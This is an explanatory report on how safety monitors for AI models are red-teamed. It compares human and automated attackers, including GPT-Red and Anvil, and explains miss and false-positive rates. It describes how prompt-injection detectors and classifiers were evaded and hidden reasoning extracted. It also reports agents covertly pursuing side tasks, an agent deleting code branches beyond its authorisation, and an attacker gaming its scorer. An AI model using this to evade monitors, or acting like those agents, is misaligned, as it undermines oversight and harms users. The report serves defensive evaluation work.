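# Human or model-generated attacks for testing AI safety monitors

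## What is a safety monitor, and what does it mean to red-team one?

A safety monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Companies run monitors alongside their models because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. A user may find a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. An agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools on someone's behalf, may do damage nobody asked for.

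Developers test monitors by attacking them, which is called red-teaming. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. An attacker testing a monitor tries to find harmful content or behaviour that it fails to flag. People can write the attacks, programs can generate them, and sometimes the monitored model behaves dangerously unprompted. A monitor that stops nearly everything from one of these sources may do much worse against another, so a test result means little unless the reader knows where the attacks came from.

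### What each kind of monitor reads

The most familiar monitors are text classifiers. An input classifier reads the user's request and an output classifier reads the model's answer. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. An answer that looks harmless by itself can look plainly harmful next to the question, so the company later replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the request and the answer together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power.

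A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's activations, rather than its text, for signs of harmful content. Activations are the internal numbers from which the model computes its next word. The model already produces them as it runs, so a probe takes very little extra compute. In Anthropic's current design, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier, which adds roughly 1% compute. Anthropic also found that probes and text classifiers catch partly different cases. However, only someone with access to a model's internals can run a probe on it.

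Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each response, they gave the model Claude a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far.

Monitors of agent actions have a different job, because the harm comes from what a command does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges each risky command from the company's coding agent before it runs, in place of a human clicking "approve". The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands themselves), but not the agent's own prose or anything the tools return. The engineers feared that the agent's explanations could talk the classifier into a bad decision, and hostile text enters through tool results. Adding the prose and the results made the classifier worse on their test set. Showing it only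 the tool calls gave the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested. One drawback of the design is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

Other monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to this reasoning, on agents that were covertly pursuing a side task. Access helped when an agent mentioned the side task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The study's main experiments still used only actions, because written reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what drove the behaviour. Anthropic's engineers regard monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary,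 since a model that conceals its reasoning can still trigger a rule about actions, and the reasoning may reveal a problem when the commands look innocent.

### Counting misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical test, an attacker makes 40 attempts on a coding agent, eight in each of five scenarios. The agent declines to do anything harmful in 20 attempts. In the other 20, it issues a dangerous command, and the monitor flags 15 of these commands and lets five through.

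The miss rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through. Here it is 5 of 20, or 25%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack achieves its goal. The same five missed commands give a rate of 5 of 40 attempts, or 12.5%. If they fall in three of the five scenarios, the rate per scenario is 60%. Attack success also depends on whether the agent itself refuses, so the rate can be low even when the monitor is poor.

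The agent also issues 980 harmless commands in its ordinary work, and the monitor flags 49 of them, a false-positive rate of 5%. Because harmless commands are so much more common than harmful ones, even this low rate means that 49 of the monitor's 64 alarms are false.

Suppose the operator then lowers the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the monitor raises a flag. The monitor now catches 19 of the 20 dangerous commands and flags 294 of the harmless ones. The miss rate has dropped from 25% to 5%, but the false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 30%, and the monitor is no better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. A monitor that flagged every command would miss nothing. A miss rate therefore means very little without the false-positive rate, and two monitors have to be compared at the same false-positive rate.

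Auto mode shows the same trade-off in a working product. Its classifier first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real overeager actions. Overeager actions are harmful steps that an agent takes beyond what the user has authorised, with no attacker involved.

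| | False-positive rate, real traffic | Miss rate, real overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic ships both stages because the first alone would block one harmless command in twelve, which would make the tool miserable to use. Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the second stage made the monitor worse.

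Zhang and colleagues report their results more usefully, as detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the comparison is with another monitor, these figures exclude any harm that both missed.

The same threshold can also produce different false-positive rates for different agents. *A False Average* (2026) applied one calibrated threshold to three coding agents and got a rate of 8% for two of them and 26% for the third. An operator who changes the underlying agent has to measure the false-positive rate again.

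### Where the attacks come from

Red-teaming began in the US military's Cold War simulations in the 1960s as a way to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Early work on chatbots relied on people to write the attacks. In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write half a million questions for another and used a classifier to find 18,444 offensive replies. That September, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, some 50 of whom wrote about 80% of the attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) marks a shift from crowdworkers to specialists in national-security risks. By late 2024, OpenAI was combining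 outside experts with trained attackers. In November 2026, Anthropic presented Anvil, which Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, describe as a system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks autonomously and to design better safeguards.

All of these sources of attacks are still in use. The one that takes the least effort is the static attack set, a fixed list that testers replay against each system. Such lists often start as manual work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company turns the findings of an expert campaign into repeatable automated tests for later models. The same post acknowledges that red-teaming captures risks at one moment. A fixed list therefore becomes more dated over time.

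Paid experts cost far more. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic gave testers eight forbidden queries and asked for a universal jailbreak, one attack template that works across many forbidden requests. A response counted as successful if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The attempt count excludes people whose queries the classifiers rarely refused, because they may have joined for the free access.

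Anyone can enter an open competition. CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research centre, reported that entrants at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference probed a single model for behaviour that violated its published documentation. They had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad outputs, not just that it had done so once. Judges spent the weekend assessing every report by hand.

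Automated attackers are programs that generate and refine attacks without a person writing each one. A search program produces variants of an attack, scores the results and keeps the promising ones. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) separates programs that need the target's internal parameters from those that need only its replies, a distinction that matters when an outsider attacks a commercial system.

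A language model agent can plan an attack, read the outcome and decide what to try next. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts automated attackers by what they keep between attempts, whether prompts, archives of varied attacks, or strategies, memories and tools. What an attacker keeps determines whether it can apply a lesson from one task to another.

Developers can also train an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an attack works. Perez and colleagues used this method to raise the share of questions that drew an offensive reply from 3.7% to over 40%. However, 78% of the questions from their most aggressive attacker contained the same word, because it had learned to repeat one kind of attack. OpenAI later added a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones.

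Finally, the monitored model itself can be the source of unsafe behaviour. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. No adversary was involved, so a list of malicious prompts would not include a case like this. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) builds tests for cases where the user's intent is benign or ambiguous, and measures how much of the space of unsafe outcomes a test set covers. A harder case is the optimised policy, a model whose training rewarded it for reaching a goal while avoiding detection.

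### Who writes an attack, and whether it adapts

Discussions of "human" and "automated" red-teaming tend to conflate who or what writes the attack with whether the attack adapts to how the defence responds.

| | Fixed before the test | Adapts during the test |
|---|---|---|
| **People write it** | A hand-written list, replayed | Experts or competition entrants who see what gets blocked |
| **A program writes it** | A model-generated list, replayed | A search program, an agent, or an attacker in training against this defence |

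A team of experts who work for weeks against a live system differs from a frozen list of machine-written prompts both in who writes the attacks and in whether the attacker can adapt to feedback. If the experts do better, we can't tell whether human ingenuity or the feedback made the difference. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating adaptation, because all four of its attack families were automated. Across 7,826 harmful requests, static disguises failed almost completely, and attackers that iterated on the model's refusals accounted for most of the remaining successes.

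Human testers also adapt their attacks, and how well they can do so depends on their access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government experts saw the classifiers' scores in real time as they refined their attacks, which gave them much more information than a refusal alone.

Testers can also adapt an attack to one system and then use it as a fixed test of another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or file are meant to hijack an agent. The firm Trajectory Labs optimised attacks for 72 scenarios against an older Claude model and ran each scenario ten times on newer ones. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks were a static set for these models, so an attacker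 who could adapt them to auto mode directly might do better. The monitor also had few attacks to stop, because even without it the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% per attempt.

### Three uses of red-teaming

Developers red-team a monitor to find weaknesses they can fix, to rank two versions of it, or to estimate how often it will fail in use. One exercise on auto mode involved all three. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it also let through about 2% of those the old one had caught. The miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks combined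 fell from 12% to 7%.

When the goal is to find a monitor's weaknesses, even a single atypical attack is useful if it reveals one. The best source of attacks, whether human or model, is therefore the one that finds the most varied and serious failures for a given budget.

Ranking two versions of a monitor has stricter requirements. Both versions must face equally demanding attacks at the same false-positive rate, and the developers must not have tuned either version on those attacks. If the test set contains only attacks that beat the old version, that version has a miss rate of 100% by construction, and almost any replacement will look like progress. Apollo's unseen set is better evidence than the pooled fall from 12% to 7%, which includes attacks that Anthropic had studied.

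To estimate how often a monitor will fail in use, a test needs an attack distribution (the mix of attacks it draws from) that resembles what the monitor will meet. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find failures. But harder attacks do not always produce a higher miss rate. In the earlier tests, the full auto mode classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data, many of them disguised, and 17% of the 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

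The best source of attacks may therefore differ for each use. An inventive expert or a tireless agent can be ideal for finding holes in a monitor but reveal little about how often ordinary users will encounter them. Finding no failures has the same limit. Perez and colleagues describe it as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

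## Who breaks safeguards more often, people or automated attackers?

In the most careful comparison from 2025, people broke safeguards more often than automated attackers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that an automated attacker had beaten human testers by a wide margin. Automated attackers probably have overtaken people, but the reported margins are less trustworthy because the two sides rarely had the same information, time or scoring.

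### Attackers who chose their own method

Crucible is a free website where the security company Dreadnode posts puzzles that involve attacking language models. Users solve a puzzle by extracting a hidden token, which the site verifies automatically. They can type into a chat window or send requests from a program.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles over 400 days. Users who used automation eventually solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand. These rates count each pair of user and puzzle once, however many attempts the user made. Just under 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

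Users picked their own method, so it is hard to know how much of the difference automation itself explains. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle is probably a better engineer, and more determined, than someone who types a few messages and leaves. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved anything. Most of these casual users presumably count as manual attackers.

The study's labelling adds to the problem because it depends partly on how many attempts a session contained, and making hundreds of attempts helps both people and programs succeed. Mulla and colleagues inferred from behaviour which sessions used a program. They counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. For less obvious sessions, they used a trained classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of requests, and then two language models,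 either of which could mark a session as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones.

More than half of the automated cases (187 of 347) were hybrids, in which the same user also attacked the puzzle by hand. A user who failed by hand and then succeeded with a script counted as an automated success but not as a manual failure. However, hybrids also lowered the automated average, because they succeeded 63.1% of the time, against 76.9% for purely automated cases.

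Another bias should lower automation's average success rate. Few people would write a program for a puzzle that takes two minutes by hand, so automation was used disproportionately on hard puzzles. Mulla and colleagues give this as a reason not to read too much into the speed of manual solvers, whose median time was 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Comparing users within each puzzle removes this bias, and in that comparison automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles. But several of those rates rest on one or two automated solves, and the users still differed in skill and patience. Only a study that randomly assigned users to a method could separate the effect of the method from that of the person.

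The data show that repeated attempts help. The success rate was 2% per attempt, but 49% when all of a user's attempts at a puzzle were counted together. A program can keep trying at much lower cost than a person can.

### A crowd against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human attackers with an automated one on the same scenarios. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which the team tailored to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

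The comparison with human attackers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The attacks were prompt injections, and each counted as a success if the agent carried out the attacker's task, whether or not it also completed the user's.

The automated attacker was a search program. One language model wrote new versions of an attack, and another rated each version from 1 to 10 based on the agent's response. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

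The team collected human attacks through an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote their attacks in a text box, submitted them one at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

Human participants and the automated search program both attacked the same 29 scenarios. Between them, the participants broke all 29, while the program broke 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the program beat the other two. The best person's lead of six percentage points amounts to about two scenarios, so the program was roughly as good as a strong individual and clearly worse than the participants as a group.

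#### Four detectors under static and adaptive attack

Four of the 12 defences were detectors, which read incoming text and flag hidden instructions, so this report counts them as safety monitors. Nasr and colleagues tested each detector first with AgentDojo's standard attack, which is a single fixed template, and then with the search program. The results below are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed with the detector in place.

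| Detector | Success per scenario, fixed template | Success per scenario, search program | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Across the four detectors and four agent models in the study, the search program's success rate was 49 to 91 percentage points higher than the template's. The program's rate differed from the crowd's by 31 points and from the best individual's by six. The comparison is rough because the sets of scenarios differ somewhat, but an attacker's ability to adapt clearly mattered more than whether it was human. The static disguises that failed in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* fit the same pattern.

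The results for GPT-5 Mini show that a fixed template can be badly misleading. The template never succeeded against this model, with or without a detector, so a static test would have given all four detectors a perfect score while showing no benefit from using them. The search program broke 75% of scenarios with no detector and 49% with PIGuard, so PIGuard did reduce successful attacks.

PIGuard appeared more robust, but with it in place the Gemini agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector, which suggests a very high false-positive rate. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this robustness would last if someone tuned PIGuard to an acceptable rate.

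The detectors did slow the program down. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took 13 queries without a detector and 21 to 46 with one. The extra queries could matter if the operator bans accounts after a few flagged attempts, but they could matter much less if attackers can practise elsewhere.

#### Why success per submission misleads

The competition also produced a puzzling set of numbers. For each defence, the organisers ran the same task with and without it and calculated the share of submissions that succeeded. These are the rates for PromptGuard:

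| Agent's model | Success per submission, PromptGuard | Success per submission, no detector | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.8% | 9.3% | +14.5 |
| Grok 4 | 8.9% | 1.5% | +7.4 |
| Command A Reasoning | 12.0% | 5.4% | +6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 7.8% | 4.7% | +3.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 1.0% | 0.6% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 1.3% | 1.4% | −0.1 |

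The success rate rose for five of the six models when the organisers added a detector. On a different task, it rose for four of six models with the Protect AI detector, in one case from 12.8% to 32.5%.

A detector that only blocks text should not make an agent easier to hijack. More likely, different people, or the same people with different habits, submitted attacks to the two versions. An entrant might solve the undefended version first, then reuse the working attack on the defended one. The prizes may also have contributed, because the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave entrants with a working attack a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it. Nasr and colleagues add that beginners, or people who spam the submission form, may account for most of the entries in an open competition.

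The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but any of them would make the rate per submission a poor measure of robustness, because that rate depends on how often people resubmit failures and successes. In the Protect AI task, the rates for two versions of GPT-5 round to zero with and without the detector, although the paper reports that competitors beat every challenge. A rate per scenario avoids this problem, provided the reader knows how many people tried and how often.

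### The lead changes hands in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. Training used self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defenders learn together. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and also finishing their original task, so they could not succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text.

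To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI built an internal copy of a prompt-injection arena that Dziemian and colleagues introduced in 2025. GPT-Red and the human red-teamers independently attacked GPT-5.1 in a fixed set of scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

The gap is large, but the announcement omits how many people took part, what they earned and how many attempts either side made. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the people's 13% success rate came from a large, well-paid crowd or from a few people who spent an afternoon on it. The test also seems to have measured the model's own resistance to injection, with no separate monitor, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people and programs evade monitors.

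OpenAI's other tests are some evidence that GPT-Red's skill extends beyond the arena. After practising on a simulation, it attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office and achieved all three of its goals, which involved changing prices and cancelling another customer's order. In ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, it also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only prompted to attack, so training a model to attack added something beyond general ability.

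An attacker's success rate can also fall sharply once a defender has trained against it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against the Sol version of that model in about one attempt in 2,000. The model has improved against those attacks, but a new group of human attackers or an unfamiliar program would test it better than GPT-Red.

#### Anvil against experts and bounty hunters

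Anthropic's comparison is more directly relevant to monitors. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks against its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported the main result on 20 October.

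Anthropic published a fuller account of the system, Anvil, around 13 November. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, describes how it works. Anvil starts several independent Claude agents, which attack a model and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can supply starting strategies. Each agent reads the target's response, adjusts its next request and keeps going until it gets past the safeguards or runs out of budget.

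Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas:

| Target | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity classifiers: 8 questions, 3 classifier versions | In one bounty, 430 hours over more than seven weeks produced a high-severity jailbreak on 1 question and weaker ones on 3 | More severe findings than people in 23 of 24 pairings and a tie in the other, with seriously harmful answers within 24 to 48 hours |
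| Cyber safeguards: 6 tasks, 4 model endpoints | Experts tried 22 of 24 pairings and reported breaking 11 | Broke all 24, with first successes after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Protection of hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

The biosecurity comparison is the most informative for monitors because both sides faced the same questions and classifiers. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average at equal numbers of requests, so its advantage did not come from making more requests. Anthropic then compared the two best universal jailbreak candidates that people had submitted in the latest bounty with three of Anvil's. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

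In the cyber tests, a model had to carry out a whole simulated attack without triggering its safeguards, and Anthropic's rule required it to complete every step itself. The experts reported 11 successes, but Anthropic checked their records and found that in nine of them, a helper model with weaker safeguards or none had written or run some of the attack code. That leaves the experts with two valid successes in 22.

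The rule makes sense for testing whether the safeguards hold, but a real attacker would have no reason to follow it and would use any available helper. For estimating the risk to the outside world, 11 of 22 is the more relevant figure, though Anvil leads on either count.

Although Anvil got a perfect score, 智东西 reports that the safeguards increased the number of messages it needed by up to 28 times. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. An operator who watches for suspicious accounts has many more chances to notice the longer attacks. When an attacker eventually succeeds every time, only the effort required can distinguish a stronger monitor from a weaker one.

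The last test was whether attackers could extract the hidden reasoning that Anthropic's models produce before they answer, which the company tries to keep from leaking. The experts needed 102,200 requests to get their first leak and Anvil needed 435, but the first success in any search depends heavily on luck. A more reliable comparison is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of its 76 target tasks by the time it had made 102,200 requests. The worst leaks on the two sides were about equally severe, so Anvil's lead in this test was in speed and coverage.

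### How fair were the contests?

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper on how to divide the work between people and programs, points out that red-teaming has no standard definition of success. Each of these teams therefore chose its own measure. Mulla and colleagues counted users who eventually solved a puzzle, Nasr and colleagues counted scenarios that at least one person in a crowd broke, and Anthropic compared the severity of the best findings. The result depends on the measure and on the resources each side had.

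#### Classifier scores

A monitor's scores help an attacker more than refusals alone. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each detector's confidence score, but didn't tell the human participants that a defence might be present. The participants got some feedback from watching the agent work, but the program still had more information about the detector. The participants did better anyway, so the difference in access cannot explain their lead. With equal access, they would probably have led by more, at least in the number of attempts they needed.

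The same advantage may have helped Anvil win. Anthropic's previous automated system had no tools for probing classifier scores or exploring complex strategies, which implies that Anvil has both. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks and its predecessor completed 75, though other changes to the system may account for some of the 43 extra tasks. If bounty participants saw only refusals, part of Anvil's lead over them reflects better access rather than better attacks. In that case, Anvil's results are a good guide to what a well-informed tester can find, and roughly an upper bound on what the same system could do with only an outsider's access.

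#### Strategies and unguarded models

Researchers could also give Anvil strategies to start from. If these came from earlier human campaigns, people deserve some of the credit for Anvil's results. A cleaner experiment would run Anvil once with the strategies and once without, and give the human testers the same strategies.

Anvil also depends on a model that will carry out attacks. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the Claude model that drives it, they blocked 97% of red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. A bounty hunter who wants help from a commercial model would run into similar obstacles. The comparison was therefore between people and a developer with an unguarded frontier model, which few outsiders have. That comparison is adequate for a company that wants to find its own weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about the attackers a monitor will meet this year.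 Open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, may narrow the gap between those attackers and the developer.

#### Time and money

The bounty's seven weeks and Anvil's two days measure only elapsed time. The bounty's 430 hours were human work, whereas Anvil ran many agents at once, so it could have done a great deal of work in two days. Anvil also did better at equal numbers of requests, which is much stronger evidence than the difference in elapsed time. Still, elapsed time may matter most to a developer with a few days before a release.

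Budgets are even harder to equalise. The $20,000 in Nasr and colleagues' competition comes to less than $40 per participant, and $14,600 of it went to the top seven. Most entrants worked for fun or for a small chance of winning. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, and the human team in the arena probably had a much smaller budget. People with months of funding and a large bonus for each success might have done far better than 13%.

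Comparing people and automated attackers by number of queries is also misleading, because a program can send hundreds of requests while a person thinks about one. Nasr and colleagues warn that an automated attacker may need more queries and still take less time or find more weaknesses.

#### One attacker or a crowd

Scoring a crowd as a single attacker that succeeds whenever any member does greatly favours people. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so the crowd can score almost perfectly even though nearly everyone in it fails.

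The search program in Nasr and colleagues' study ran only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. If it had the same 69% chance of breaking every scenario and the runs were independent, a second run would raise its success rate to 1 − 0.31², or about 90%. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, and the program may fail on some every time, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, part of the gap between the program's 69% and the human attackers' 100% comes from comparing one program with hundreds of people.

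The appropriate score depends on the purpose. A test of whether people or programs are better attackers should compare individual people with individual automated runs of similar effort. An operator who wants to know whether a monitor will withstand attacks should count the crowd as one attacker, because a monitor on a public system faces everyone at once and a single published jailbreak may be enough to defeat it.

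Anthropic's biosecurity test used the scoring that is harder for an automated attacker, since Anvil had to match the best that all the bounty participants had found between them. The result is therefore more impressive than a win over a typical participant would be. However, Anthropic set the goal, built the attacker and judged the result.

#### People with programs

The "human" attacks were not always purely human either. Anthropic's experts sent about 2.04 million requests over the whole campaign, and took more than 27 hours and about 102,200 requests to find their first substantial leak of hidden reasoning. If those last two figures describe the same work, they sent roughly one request per second, which is faster than anyone can type. Mulla and colleagues' study would have counted them as automated attackers, because it classified any session with more than 40 requests in a minute as automated.

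That contest is better described as experts with their own scripts against agents that chose each next step themselves. The agents needed far fewer requests, about 132,000 in total. Sending more requests evidently did not by itself help the experts much. In Crucible, by contrast, the automated side made far more attempts.

### What survives the corrections

Two of the inequalities in the 2025 contest partly cancel out, because the search program had more information about the detectors but competed alone against a large group of people. The results suggest that a good automated attacker was by then about as strong as a good individual, and that a large group could still find attacks the program missed.

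In the 2026 results, by contrast, automated attackers did better than people, and no single correction seems large enough to reverse that. In the cyber tests, the experts succeeded on half the pairings they tried, even counting every success with a helper model, while Anvil succeeded on all of them. In biosecurity, Anvil beat the combined findings of the crowd. GPT-Red's 84%, against 13% for people, is weaker evidence because little is known about those people, but it agrees with the other results.

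These figures don't establish a trend, though. People broke 100% of the scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' competition and 13% in OpenAI's arena nine months later. The drop is surely not just a decline in people's skill, since the scenarios, the target models and the effort all changed. Nobody has compared the same automated attacker with similar groups of people in both years, and the companies that ran the 2026 contests had built the winning attackers.

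Automated attackers may have overtaken people when they did because they improve whenever their underlying models do. Anvil, for example, generally broke more safeguards when it ran on a stronger Claude model. Human testers have to keep learning new systems, and Anthropic found that its contractors and bounty hunters struggled more as the safeguards got stronger.

All of these contests had clear goals, such as a token to extract, a task to complete or a harmful answer to grade. Automated attackers rely on such goals to score their attempts, and they exploit flaws in the scoring. One of Nasr and colleagues' programs, trained by reinforcement learning, raised its score without showing any real weakness in the defence, and the team had to check the successful attacks by hand. Automatic scoring also failed in some cases during the competition, and human judges settled the appeals.

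The form of the attack may matter too. *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a news summary, reports that OpenAI still needs people for image-based and multi-turn attacks. Anvil already works over several turns, so the multi-turn limit does not apply to all automated attackers. Unclear goals are a harder obstacle. These contests never required an attacker to judge whether a user would have agreed to an agent's action. That is the judgement Anthropic's auto mode classifier most often got wrong in the misses its engineers examined.

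## Do people and automated attackers find the same weaknesses?

People and automated attackers find many of the same weaknesses. In the most detailed comparison, from Anthropic's biosecurity tests, bug bounty participants and an automated attacker called Anvil attacked the same eight questions. The participants found a wider range of attack strategies, but Anvil got better results from most of the strategies that both used.

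### What Anvil and the bounty hunters had in common

Anthropic sampled attack records from both human and automated attackers. Claude then summarised the approach in each record and sorted the approaches into 54 clusters, 智东西 reports. Each cluster is a general strategy, such as spreading a request over several turns of conversation, rather than a particular wording.

| Who found the strategy | Clusters | How well it worked |
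|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

People therefore found 48 of the 54 strategies (89%) and Anvil found 36 (67%). A developer who relied on people alone would have missed six, and one who relied on Anvil alone would have missed 18.

Anvil's higher scores in the shared clusters are probably not due to chance. If the two sides were equally good at carrying out a strategy, Anvil would score higher in 21 or more of the 30 clusters only about 2% of the time. The median of 0.65 is weaker evidence because it comes from only six clusters, and a different result in one or two of them could change it a lot.

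The people-only strategies may have scored so low because they are poor strategies, which Anvil might have tried briefly and dropped. Or people may have carried them out badly, since they usually got weaker results than Anvil from the strategies that both used. In that case, some of the 18 could be much more dangerous if a capable agent used them. Anthropic could test this by giving the 18 to Anvil as starting strategies.

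The 18 extra strategies did not help people find a worse jailbreak than Anvil's on any question. The extra breadth still matters to a developer because a classifier that Anthropic strengthened only against Anvil's attacks might remain open to strategies that Anvil never used. An outsider could take one of those strategies and let an agent refine it.

The 48 strategies came from many bounty hunters, and any one of them surely used far fewer. Anvil's agents all run on Claude models and probably tend to produce similar ideas. OpenAI deliberately recruits outside testers with different backgrounds, including natural science, cybersecurity, regional politics and languages. The bounty hunters' advantage may therefore come more from their variety than from their being human. Running Anvil on several unrelated models would help to separate these two explanations.

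### How many strategies did both sides miss?

The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If most of the second batch already have marks, the first catch must have covered most of the population.

Anvil found 30 of the 48 strategies that people found, or 62.5%. Suppose it was just as good at finding the strategies that people missed. Its six exclusive finds would then be 62.5% of those, which implies 9.6 such strategies in all, 3.6 of them still undiscovered. The usual formula multiplies the two sides' totals and divides by the overlap, and it gives the same answer:

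48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6 strategies in total

So by this estimate, the two sides together missed only about four strategies.

The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a strategy people have found is no more likely than any other to turn up in Anvil's search. In practice, some strategies are easier than others for everyone to find.

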